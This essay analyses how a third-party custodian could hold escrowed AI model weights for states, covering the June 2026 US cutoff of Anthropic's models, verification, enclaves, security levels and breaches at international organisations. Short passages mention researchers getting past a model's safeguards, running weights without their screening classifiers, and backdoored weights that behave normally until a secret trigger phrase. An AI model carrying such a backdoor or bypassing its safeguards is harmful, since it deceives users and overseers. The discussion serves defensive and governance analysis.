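# Choosing a custodian for escrowed AI model weights

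## What is deposited, for whom, and how a custodian can fail

In weight escrow, a third party holds a copy of an AI model's weights and releases it only on agreed conditions. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them, along with the supporting software and enough specialised chips, can run the model without help from the company that made it. Most users of the leading American models instead send requests over the internet to machines that the company controls, so the company or its government can end the service. Escrow is a possible remedy for states that fear losing a foreign model they rely on and that cannot build a comparable one or have agreed not to.

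The depositor is the company or state that hands over the weights. A beneficiary state may receive or use them once the release condition occurs, typically a cutoff of access. The custodian holds the weights, or the keys to an encrypted copy stored elsewhere. Its vault is in a host state, whose police can enter it and whose courts can issue orders. Even if the depositor's government signs nothing, it can forbid the deposit, and its export law may still apply to the copy abroad.

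The custodian can release a model in two ways. It can hand over the weights, after which the beneficiary can copy them as often as it likes and nobody can take them back. Or it can run the model itself and answer the beneficiary's requests. The custodian then keeps the weights, but it has to operate a data centre, and the beneficiary depends on a new supplier.

### The cutoff of June 2026

Until the summer of 2026, when a government cut off access to a frontier AI model, the case for such an arrangement rested on other kinds of software. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) notes that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after a US executive order, and that a French judge at the International Criminal Court has lost access to American digital services under US sanctions.

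On 9 June 2026 the American AI company Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners who use it to find and fix weaknesses in software. Three days later the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the company a letter requiring a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model. He counted remote use by any foreign person as a transfer, even use by Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had until then consistently advised companies that remote use of software was not an export.

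The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had about ninety minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a note by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

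Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported from Lutnick's letter that he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The order's trigger was a narrower finding by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify software flaws. Anthropic replied that weaker models already on the market could find the same flaws. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of US export control, later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require it.

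On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence rule for Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored the model to a set of US organisations. He withdrew the controls on 30 June, and service resumed the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). Noqta (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if "circumstances change".

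Allied governments took the episode badly. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, protested that Europe was a trusted partner, and that Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, spoke of an "Anthropic kill switch". The European Union negotiated with the White House, not the company, to regain access (The Next Web, 2026). It also wanted firmer assurances for the future. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) recounts that Roberto Viola, the Commission's senior digital official, went to Washington to sign the EU into Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain alliance. His first request was guaranteed access to American chips and models, but he came home without even an informal promise. Lutnick had floated privileged access for "trusted partners" at the G7 summit in June, but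 a commentary from CEPA, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the United States could withdraw this privilege at will.

It is debatable whether any of this should be called a "kill switch". Reiners considers the European fear overblown because officials reacted hastily to a security report with the only tool they had, and a government that wanted to coerce its allies could do so with less harm to itself. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* reaches much the same view, but grants that the dependence is real. On the public evidence, they are probably right about the motive. But a hospital or ministry can lose its model whatever the motive, which matters mostly to whoever drafts a release condition.

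Release conditions are hard to draft. If the allies had held an escrow right in June that applied after ten days without service, the custodian would have released the weights on 22 June. The dispute ended eight days later, but the allies would have kept the weights for good. A thirty-day clause would have released nothing and left them without the model throughout the dispute. If the contract doesn't say whether a suspension that also affects the depositor's own citizens counts as a cutoff, the custodian has to decide during a dispute between governments.

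The June case also makes it harder to decide what to deposit. Part of Fable 5's protection comes from classifiers, which are smaller, separate AI systems that screen requests and block the dangerous ones. A state that received the weights could run them without the classifiers, and would then have something much closer to Mythos 5, which Anthropic had made available only to selected partners.

### A copy held for use, or an asset held hostage

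Escrow could also be used between states, though the custodian's role would be quite different. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a United States that has pulled far ahead in AI and wants to convince its rivals that it will not use its lead to threaten their survival. Because its word alone may not persuade them, it could transfer money, other assets or computing power to an independent third party and forfeit them if it broke its promise. Patell and Guest class the idea as speculative and think it very unlikely that the United States would accept it today.

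When a state wants a rival to keep a promise, the rival's deposit works as a hostage. The state never needs to receive the model, because the rival's risk of losing it is enough. A custodian could therefore do its duty by destroying the model, whereas a custodian that guarantees a state access must deliver it.

Patell and Guest find three difficulties. If the custodian returns the assets on a fixed schedule, an aggressive government can wait for the last instalment and then attack. The right amount is also hard to set. A sum large enough to deter may be politically impossible, and one that looks enormous now could be trivial to a country that powerful AI has made rich. Finally, a country strong enough to overrun its rivals might take its property back by force. Patell and Guest offer two partial answers. The United States could keep AI chips in a jurisdiction over which it has little control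 and go on using them remotely, which would make an indefinite deposit bearable. The custodian could also destroy the assets at the first sign of aggression, so that an attacker would have to strike the victim and the vault at the same time.

Chips suit this purpose much better than weights do. A company that deposits weights keeps its own copy, so it loses nothing if the custodian destroys the deposit. Forfeiture would deter the company only if it meant giving the model to a rival, which would spread the capability that raised concern. Escrow of weights is more naturally used to guarantee access.

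### What exists so far

No government or company appears to have announced a working escrow of frontier model weights for the benefit of states, though one could exist under a private contract. The nearest arrangement covers ordinary software. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to store backup copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland, and to give European partner companies the legal right to use that code if a court required Microsoft to suspend its services.

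Microsoft's Swiss repository has most of the parts of an escrow arrangement, including a depositor, a host state, a release condition and beneficiaries, which are companies rather than states. But Microsoft named no independent custodian, and the repository holds the code that runs a cloud service, not model weights. The release condition is also narrow. Lutnick's order of 12 June came from a minister, not a court, so on a literal reading a similar order would not have opened the repository. In *One year on*, Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel (2026) report for Microsoft that its promise to contest suspension orders in court is now binding in its contracts with European governments, and that it has a continuity partnership with Delos Cloud, a German provider. They do not mention the Swiss repository.

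Policy proposals mostly stop at promises of access. A workshop of Stanford and Carnegie researchers, summarised in Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, discussed offering "assured access" to frontier models in exchange for safety and security commitments. One obstacle was that many countries do not regard the United States as a credible long-term partner. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, argues that most nations will reject any binding treaty on extreme AI risks unless it includes access. He compares the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which paired limits on nuclear weapons with a commitment to share peaceful nuclear technology, and adds that much of the Global South thinks the nuclear powers delivered too little. He proposes open models and pooled computing power. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit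 Sharing*, sort the options into sharing resources, access or financial proceeds, and warn that some arrangements create a dependence that the leading states can exploit. Escrow addresses that weakness because a copy in a vault does not depend on the supplier's continuing goodwill. The research group Forethought comes closer to escrow with a plan to split a model's weights among several states.

A serious objection to the whole idea of escrow is that nobody can stockpile AI capability, because serving a model takes a large and continuous supply of computing power. Leicht makes this argument in *Import Imperatives*, which separates three risks for countries that import AI: rising prices, squeezed supply and outright cutoff. He is plainly right about the need for chips. A deposit is useless to a state with no data centre, and it ages while the depositor builds better models.

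But to guard against a full cutoff, Leicht's own advice is to keep some secure national infrastructure and stay close to a friendly developer of somewhat weaker models. An escrowed model could serve the same purpose as that developer's models. It would probably be more capable on the day of release, but its advantage would shrink every month. How much it would add depends on the freely downloadable alternatives. Reiners rates the Chinese open-weight models as comparable to American ones and much cheaper to run, whereas Leicht puts open models about a generation behind. If Reiners is right, the ordinary deposit is worth little, and escrow matters mainly for the few capabilities that no developer makes freely available.

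### Four ways to fail

Wrongful withholding occurs when the custodian fails to release the weights when the agreement requires it. The custodian may be acting in bad faith, but it may also honestly doubt that the release condition has been met, a court in the host state may forbid the release, or a powerful government may threaten the custodian. The beneficiary notices at once and suffers the harm. A late release can repair part of the damage if the emergency is still going on.

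In a wrongful release, the weights reach someone not entitled to them, through theft, a leak, coercion or a bad decision. The release may go unnoticed for months, and it cannot be undone because the recipient can make any number of copies. The depositor loses its most valuable secret. If the model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, the release may also harm people in countries with no connection to the escrow.

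A custodian can also simply lose the deposit, if fire, sabotage or a misplaced key leaves it without a usable copy. The depositor still has its own copy and can replace the deposit in an afternoon while relations are good, but it may not do so in a cutoff.

The last failure is a deposit that no longer works. The files are intact and the custodian releases them on time, but the model does not run because supporting software is missing or the beneficiary has the wrong kind of chips. A careless or reluctant depositor can cause this without breaking any seal. Unless someone has tested the deposit, the beneficiary discovers the problem only when it needs the model.

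A measure that guards against one of these failures can make another more likely. Suppose a vault has a 1% chance each year of losing its copy in an accident and a 1% chance of a thief getting in. Adding a second vault in another country, with the same but independent risks, cuts the chance of accidents destroying both copies in one year to 0.01%, but raises the chance of at least one successful theft to almost 2%. Procedural rules can have the same effect. Requiring the depositor to countersign every release stops a corrupt vault official from giving the weights away alone, but it also lets the depositor's government block a rightful release by ordering the company not to sign.

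So calling a custodian "safe" means little without knowing which failure a state fears most. A depositor will tend to fear that the custodian will release the weights, and a beneficiary that it will withhold them, but both have to agree on the same custodian.

### The candidates and the tests

Five kinds of custodian could hold the weights. An international agency could do so under a treaty, answering to its member states as the International Atomic Energy Agency does when it inspects nuclear sites. A neutral state (Switzerland is the usual example) could keep them under its own law and protection. A central-bank institution such as the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which holds deposits for the world's central banks, could keep them as another account. A commercial escrow agent, like those that already keep source code for software customers, could hold them under a private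 contract. Or several holders in different countries could share the task, each keeping a full copy or one piece of the decryption key.

Custodians can be compared on four criteria, the first two of which are technical competence and security. Technical competence is the ability to check that a deposit is complete and to keep it usable as software and chips change. A custodian without it will end up with weights that no one can run. Security is the ability to protect the weights from theft, including by the intelligence services of the most capable states and by disloyal members of the custodian's own staff.

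A custodian has legitimacy when depositors and beneficiaries both accept its right to decide whether the release condition has occurred. Legitimacy depends on who appoints the decision-makers and who has a vote, and it matters most when a decision goes against one side.

Exposure to pressure is the extent to which outsiders can make the custodian act against the agreement by means other than theft, such as court orders, sanctions, or threats to its budget or staff. A custodian with excellent security and wide acceptance can still score badly if one government provides most of its funding. Anthropic believed the order of 12 June was a mistake and said so publicly, but obeyed it the same evening.

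## Technical competence: keeping a deposited model usable

How much a custodian has to know about AI depends on what it agrees to do. It can store an encrypted file, hold the keys that open the file, or run the model and answer the beneficiaries' requests. One institution could do all three jobs, but they require such different staff and equipment that it may be better to divide them among several institutions.

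### Storing, holding keys, running

Storing a model's weights is easy. A trillion parameters, the individual numbers in a model, take up 2 terabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a portable drive. Newer models use fewer bytes per parameter. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for anyone to download in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, but its files total about 1.56 terabytes according to the chipmaker AMD (2026), or a little over half a byte per parameter. A custodian can store the weights without AI chips or staff who understand AI. It needs a guarded room, a spare copy, and technicians who move the data to new drives every few years and check that nothing has changed.

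An encryption key takes up only a few dozen bytes. Its holder needs hardware security modules (tamper-resistant devices that use a key without revealing it) and a small staff who follow a strict procedure, such as having two people present at every operation. Most of the difficulty is legal, because the staff must know whose instructions are valid when two governments disagree.

Running the model is far more demanding. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from vLLM, an open-source project that makes software for running models, Kimi K3 barely fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least sixteen of the B200 model. The cloud provider Spheron (2026) calculates that eight B200s fall about 25 gigabytes short of the memory required. In November, Spheron was renting out eight B300s for $53.92 an hour, or about $470,000 a year for one server. That was a "spot" rate,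 which usually lets the provider take the machines back at short notice. A country's hospitals and ministries would need many servers. A custodian that promised them uninterrupted service would have to pay for the machines, or for guaranteed access to them, even in years when nobody used them.

Skilled engineers may be harder to find than chips. To run Kimi K3, vLLM's developers had to redesign how their program reuses earlier work, and on release day the software ran only as a ready-made package because it relied on pre-release versions of other programs. Moonshot contributed some of the low-level code and published it, which allowed an independent programmer to make it faster. The maker of a closed model may publish no such code, so the custodian's engineers would have to learn from the depositor's engineers before a cutoff, while the depositor's staff are still free to answer questions.

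An international agency or a central-bank institution could plausibly store files or hold keys with the kind of staff it already has. To run a frontier model, it would have to build a new department or hire a cloud company, which would then in effect be a second custodian.

### Checking a deposit

When a company delivers a drive that it says contains its best model, the custodian's first step is to compute a hash of each file. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, which changes if even one bit of the file changes. In 2025 an industry group published a common format for signing these hashes, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) introduced as a way to verify that a model is authentic and has not been tampered with. As NVIDIA describes the format, the developer lists the hash of every file and signs the whole list, so that the weights, the configuration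 and the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units that the model reads) are verified together.

A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has altered the files since the depositor signed them, but not that they were the right files. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) point out that developers rarely use cryptography to tie their claims about a model's origins and testing to the files. An escrow agreement can at least require the depositor to sign a statement that the fingerprint belongs to the version it sells, which makes a false deposit a provable breach of contract.

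The custodian then does a test load by decrypting the files on a machine with no outside network connection, starting the model and giving it tasks. The isolation keeps the weights from leaking and also exposes missing parts, because software that tries to download them will fail. A missing part can be small. Kimi K3, for example, needs a Python program to build each request in the exact form the model expects, and other code to separate the reasoning, answer and tool calls in its output. If the deposit lacked the request-building program, it could still pass the fingerprint check and the model could load without an error, but give poor answers.

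The custodian then has to compare the deposit with the model that customers use. It can send the same large set of questions to both, reaching the commercial service through ordinary customer accounts so that the depositor doesn't know which requests are tests. Individual answers vary from one run to the next, so the custodian has to compare scores over many questions. Scores may differ even if the weights are the same, because the commercial service may add hidden instructions and its classifiers block requests that the bare model would answer. A large gap in ability, though, would suggest that the depositor has handed over an older or smaller model. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, lists the silent substitution of weaker models among the known risks of commercial AI services, so the custodian can't treat the public version as a fixed standard. After a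 cutoff, the custodian may have nothing to compare the deposit with.

Finally, the supporting code may come as a ready-made software package, which is convenient but may work only on the chips for which the depositor built it. Spheron notes that Kimi K3 also runs on Nvidia's older H100 chips, but needs 32 of them and different low-level code. The custodian should therefore rebuild the software from source, test it on the kind of chips each beneficiary owns, and repeat the test when the beneficiary replaces them. Commercial escrow firms sell such checks for ordinary software.

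A deposit that passes every test may still contain a backdoor. Nobody can review weights line by line as programmers review code. A model altered to behave normally except when it meets a secret phrase will pass every test that leaves out the phrase, as tianpan.co's *Sign Your Weights* (2026) explains. Sharif cites research in which attackers tampered with compressed models and got them past all the standard security checks 88.7% of the time. A state that fears being cut off by a foreign government may well fear backdoors too. If the weights are signed, the state knows whom to blame, which is some deterrent, but a signature is no help when the depositor planted the backdoor.

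### When the custodian cannot read the file

All the checks after the fingerprint require someone to open the deposit, and a depositor will want as few people as possible to do that. The cautious arrangement is to give the custodian an encrypted file and no key. However, well-encrypted data looks random, so the custodian cannot tell a frontier model from 2 terabytes of noise, and it can take a valid fingerprint of either. It can guarantee only that the file it releases is the file it received. It would not notice if the depositor had used the wrong key, left out half the model or cheated.

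Confidential computing lets a custodian test a model without seeing its weights. The software runs in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a walled-off part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. Anthropic's paper on the subject quotes a definition that also requires attestation, in which the hardware proves what code is running inside. In an escrow, the two sides would first agree on a test program. The depositor would release the decryption key only to an enclave that proved it was running that exact program. The program would then decrypt the deposit, test the model and report only the scores and the file's fingerprint. From these, the custodian would learn that this particular file contains a working model of a certain ability.

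This would be a large improvement on blind storage, and much of the hardware is already on sale, but the custodian would still rely on other people's work. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, warn that even the most advanced enclaves depend on dozens of components, and that a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. They add that the industry has no common standard for checking enclaves from different chipmakers, and that the hardware vendor manages the keys by default. The main vendors (Nvidia, AMD and Intel) are American, which is a problem if the escrow is meant to guard against a cutoff by the US government. Attestation also verifies only the test program, so a certified result is worthless if the questions are too easy.

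The same technique can control what happens after release. In September 2026 the American company OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for models that run on a customer's own machines. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the exchange. The customer's machine requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. Its processor, and where required its AI chip, returns signed evidence that ties the challenge to the software it is running. The broker checks that the signatures are valid, that the evidence is fresh, and that no certificate has been revoked. If everything matches, the broker sends a decryption key that only that running software can use.

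OPAQUE reports running the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but the public demonstration runs as one ordinary program with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 tests in the accompanying suite check the protocol's logic but not the cryptographic verification of AI chips. OPAQUE also concedes that the broker cannot tell a genuine signature from one made by an attacker who has physically extracted a signing key from a chip.

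For escrow, the standard could offer an option between handing over the weights for good and running the model on the beneficiary's behalf. The beneficiary would hold the encrypted file and run it on its own approved machines, but could not copy the weights freely. However, OPAQUE designed the system to protect the model's builder, who sets the conditions and can withdraw access later. A beneficiary that accepted those terms could still lose access to the model. To prevent this, the custodian would have to operate the broker, and the depositor would have to give up the right to change the conditions on its own.

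### Sealed hardware and locked models

Gekker and colleagues propose going further with a "secure weight module" that would store a model and do all its computing inside one tamper-resistant enclosure. Outsiders could send requests and get answers, but the hardware would have no instruction for copying the weights. A custodian could deliver these modules to a beneficiary in advance and switch them on after a cutoff, so releasing the model would no longer mean permanently losing control of it.

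Nobody can buy the complete module yet, and Gekker and colleagues put it several years from production. They cite estimates from leading firms that developing enclosures to resist the most capable states would alone take 18 months to four years. Existing security modules hold fairly simple chips, whereas this one would need to hold the equivalent of a full AI processor. They also acknowledge that a patient user could train a second model on the first model's answers until it imitated the first, a technique called distillation, and that this problem is unsolved for many uses. Updating would also be awkward. A new version of the model might need a new module because the design keeps the weights in memory that can be written only once, and changes to the device's basic software can disturb the attestation that proves the device is genuine.

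According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), a start-up called Taalas builds a single model permanently into the transistors of a chip, which then produces about 17,000 tokens (word fragments) a second for each user, roughly ten times the speed of ordinary AI chips. Such a chip would spare a custodian most of the trouble with supporting software, but it could never run a different model.

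Model locking would start earlier, during training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes AI chips that encrypt a model's weights as they train it. The developer could test the model, but nobody could use it outside authorised machines until an oversight body issued a key, perhaps with the agreement of several parties. The paper cites an estimate that this would need one to five years of research. Locking would not stop the developer from misusing the model in-house. It also suits escrow poorly, because it gives an outside body a veto over the developer's own releases when a beneficiary state needs only a spare copy. A company that hesitates to make a deposit is unlikely to accept a lock on every model it trains.

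### How fast a deposit ages

A deposited model that works perfectly may still offer little beyond the open-weight models that anyone can download. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested two such open-weight models on hacking tasks in July 2026 for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* They matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

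If open models trailed closed ones by six months in every ability, a closed model deposited on release would start six months ahead of the best open model and lose that lead over the next six months. With quarterly updates, the deposit would always be three to six months ahead. With yearly updates, it would be behind open models for half of each year, or for eight months if the gap were only four months. Any delay between a model's release and its deposit would also reduce the lead.

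AISI warns against extending its result to other abilities, and other measurements don't fully agree. *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI's page tracking the gap, puts it at four months for general ability since January 2026 and at six to seven months for hacking as of October. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found almost the opposite in GLM-5.2, a leading open model released in June. Its hacking skills matched those of a closed model from February, but its overall ability matched that of one from the previous December. The choice of test also seems to matter a good deal. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private figure may be more accurate.

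Even when the average gap between models is measured in months, there can also be a large difference in the abilities that governments care about most. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records how often models could use 41 known flaws in browser software to take full control of the program. The best closed models succeeded 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did. A deposited model with a lead that large could stay valuable for longer than the average gap suggests.

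An older deposit may also be useful to a government that refuses to run Chinese models in its ministries. Hedlin (2026) observes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Such a government should compare its deposit with the best open model it would accept, which may be much weaker than the best one available. A hospital that has built its procedures around one model may also prefer a year-old copy of it to a newer model it hasn't used. Still, on most of these figures, a deposit more than a year old would offer little that a state couldn't download, so the update schedule deserves as much attention as the vault.

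### Who can compel an update

The custodian can guard an old model, but it depends on the depositor for new versions, and the depositor depends on its government's permission to send them. Under the American order of June 2026, sending a new version of either model to a vault abroad would have been an export that required a licence. A government could therefore make an escrow outdated without cutting off anyone's access, just by delaying the licence applications for a year.

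A contract can set a deadline for updates, say thirty days after each commercial launch, and make the depositor forfeit a bond if it misses one. That would probably deal with carelessness, but it would do little against a government's order, because a company will usually forfeit a bond rather than break its own country's export law. The agreement could instead treat a missed update as a release condition, so that the beneficiary gets the last version while it is still useful. But few companies would agree to lose a model permanently because an export licence was late. If the custodian is able to run the model, a milder clause could have it run the last version for the beneficiary, without releasing the weights, until updates resumed.

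Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* concludes that products sold to governments as "sovereign" AI often change how those governments depend on the big suppliers without ending the dependence. An escrow that relies on voluntary updates would also leave them dependent. States that have promised not to build their own frontier models have the best hope of enforcing an update schedule, since they can make that promise lapse if deliveries stop, while an ordinary customer state can only withhold future purchases.

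## Security: the standard required and the record of international organizations

Keeping a deposit up to date makes it more worth stealing. A thief would avoid the expense of training the model, which according to RAND (2024), an American research institute, was a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Likely attackers include the intelligence services of powerful states. Even a beneficiary state might prefer stealing the model now to waiting for a cutoff.

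### Five levels of protection

RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should stop. A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs. SL2 should stop professionals who spend moderate effort or pick targets at random, and SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. SL4 is meant to stop the routine operations of the leading state hacking groups, each of which can mount more than a hundred such operations a year. SL5 is meant to stop the few operations that the most capable states make their top priority. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it, and the number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

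The upper levels are informed guesses. The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND presents its lists of measures as benchmarks for security teams and warns that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

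*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, gives a fuller account of the top level. Security chiefs and engineers from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse it. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of a thousand people, skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion.

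The design centres on the weight enclave, an isolated group of machines inside a larger network that itself has no connection to the outside world. Only systems that must handle the weights belong in the enclave, and they run only code that staff have tested and signed. Each enclave occupies a single physical site. A company may build several enclaves but may not link them directly by network, and must move large files between them on encrypted drives.

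Hardware also limits how fast data can leave the enclave, so that stealing a model would take impractically long even if nobody noticed. The draft does not set an exact limit. At one megabit a second, copying out the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 would take about 144 days, and at a tenth of that speed almost four years.

Thiergart and colleagues base their requirements for the building on the American rules for rooms where intelligence agencies handle their most secret material. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, shielded against stray electronic signals. Every entrance has a pair of interlocking doors, and no wireless devices are allowed. Staff fall into five tiers. The organisation interviews those in the top tier, monitors them intensively and screens them again every 13 months. Only top-tier staff may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at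 all times.

### What a closed vault can leave out

An AI company needs many of these measures because it uses its model all day. A custodian that only stores an encrypted file has no AI chips to secure and no reason to send data out over a wire, so it can set the limit on outgoing data to zero. It takes in no training data or customer requests, so it doesn't have to screen them for hidden attacks, which Thiergart and colleagues regard as an unsolved problem. Drives that are switched off leak no electronic signals. Similarly, RAND's SL5 benchmark keeps weights completely disconnected from the outside world except for production use, where RAND saw the need for more research.

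Physical and personnel security matter as much as ever, because the weights fit on a portable drive and a limit on network traffic does not stop an employee from walking out with one. The vetting, the escorts and the rule of two all still apply to a vault. Some of RAND's specialists wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, but others thought this unworkable in a company whose researchers need the model for their jobs. A custodian that rarely opens the file has an advantage here, since it could probably manage with fewer people.

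Decryption keys need a different kind of protection than weights do. The limit on outgoing data works only if the model is far larger than anything that legitimately needs to leave, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. A key is small enough to pass through any limit, and someone could copy it onto a scrap of paper. An attacker therefore gains little by breaching a vault that holds only the encrypted weights, but would have good reason to put full effort into breaching one that also holds the key.

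These savings apply only while the vault is shut. Every test load exposes the decrypted weights to outside software, and perhaps to the depositor's engineers in the room. Quarterly updates would require at least four such tests a year. A custodian that runs the model for beneficiaries would need nearly everything on the list, unless the sealed weight hardware now under discussion becomes available.

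The supporting material is harder to guard than the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that the methods behind a model, unlike its weights, cannot be isolated as a single digital object because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads. A short conversation can reveal some of them. A custodian that held only weights would have a narrower task, but a usable deposit also includes software and instructions, and a depositor may worry more about those than about the weights.

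RAND's SL5 benchmark puts security well ahead of availability and forbids any alternative way to recover a lost key. That rule suits escrow badly because following it would make a custodian with a single copy more likely to lose the deposit.

The draft standard also assumes an American organisation in several places. The strongest network encryption devices it mentions are available only to the US government and its contractors. It is also still an open question how to screen foreign citizens and staff in international offices to the same standard. An agency that recruits from a hundred countries would have to ask governments for background information when those governments may want the weights themselves.

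### How close the companies are

No AI company appears to have reached SL5. In 2024 RAND judged the level impossible at the time and thought that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. But it found that many organisations had already adopted much of what the lower levels require. As of 2026, the task force aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could then switch to it within six months of deciding to.

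Several obstacles are outside the companies' control. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking depend on the server's main processor, so an attacker who controls that processor could undermine both. Chipmakers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. New security features take years to design into a chip. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private employers can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether a company's certification of its own building is worth much.

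Gekker and colleagues similarly find that companies, governments and large AI users have yet to adopt systematic security practices, and that the leading developers face state threats that no company can counter alone. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to close the gap in the United States, covering hardware, software, personnel and buildings.

A depositor that insisted on SL5 would thus be asking the custodian for more security than the depositor has achieved. A more reasonable demand is that the vault be clearly safer than the depositor's premises. Suppose a company has a 5% chance each year of losing its weights to a thief. Depositing a copy in a vault with an independent 1% chance of theft raises the total risk to just under 6%. If the vault is as exposed as the company, the total rises to nearly 10%. A closed vault could plausibly achieve the lower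 risk, since it doesn't need the online service or most of the staff that make a company hard to defend.

### The breaches on record

International organisations have a poor reputation for security, and some have earned it by not disclosing breaches. In July 2019 intruders got into dozens of servers at the United Nations offices in Geneva and Vienna, including some used by the UN human rights office. Technicians raised the alarm about six weeks later, at the end of August. The UN told staff to change their passwords without saying why, and confirmed the breach only when The New Humanitarian, a news agency, published details from an internal report in January 2020. The intruders could have reached personnel records and commercial information. By one estimate they took about 400 gigabytes, roughly a quarter the size of Kimi K3's files.

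The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency in Montreal that sets rules for air travel, learned of a serious breach in November 2016 from an analyst at the American defence company Lockheed Martin. The intruders had gained control of email and administrators' accounts. The Canadian broadcaster CBC made the breach public more than two years later, citing documents that suggested some of the agency's own technicians had tried to conceal how badly they had handled it. ICAO was quicker to disclose the next breach. In January 2025, it confirmed the theft of about 42,000 records from job applications within days of a hacker offering its data online. The newest records dated from July 2024, so the thief may have had them for months.

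The International Committee of the Red Cross, by contrast, was open about its breach. On 18 January 2022 it discovered that intruders had been in its systems for 70 days, since 9 November 2021. They had accessed the personal details of more than 515,000 people, including detainees and families separated by war or disaster. The Red Cross announced the breach the day after discovering it, and later published the dates and an account of what had gone wrong.

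The International Criminal Court in The Hague, which has also come under US sanctions, has disclosed its breaches promptly but with little detail. It detected an intrusion in September 2023, announced it within days and called it espionage a month later. In June 2025 it reported a second sophisticated attack, again within days of detecting it. It did not publish what the attackers took or how long they had been inside in either case.

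In June 2011 the International Monetary Fund told its staff and board about a major intrusion, but the public learned of it from the press. Press reports said that the intrusion had gone on for months and that the intruders had taken emails and other documents. In February 2024 the Fund discovered that someone had broken into eleven of its email accounts. It announced this a month later and said it had found no sign that the intruder had got any further.

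In April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian officers trying to break into the network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), also in The Hague, and the Netherlands expelled them. The OPCW was then working on the case of a former Russian spy poisoned in Britain. The Dutch government made the operation public that October and reported no theft. Russia denied the accusation.

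### What the UN's inspectors found

Budgets and staffing underlie individual breaches, and the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, an independent oversight body, examined both across the UN system. *Cybersecurity in the United Nations system organizations* (Flores Callejas, Afifi and Lozinskiy, 2021) used questionnaires and 45 interviews to cover the UN Secretariat, UN funds, programmes and specialised agencies, and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

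The inspectors quote a 2018 estimate that the UN system spent less than 1% of its money on information technology, and less than 1% of that on security. In industry, security's share of IT spending was around 7%. On the UN figures, an organisation with a budget of $1 billion would spend under $100,000 a year on protecting its data. The inspectors could not confirm the estimate because most organisations have no separate budget line for security. They also caution that spending is a weak indicator of how well an organisation is protected, and most organisations told them that their security spending had recently increased.

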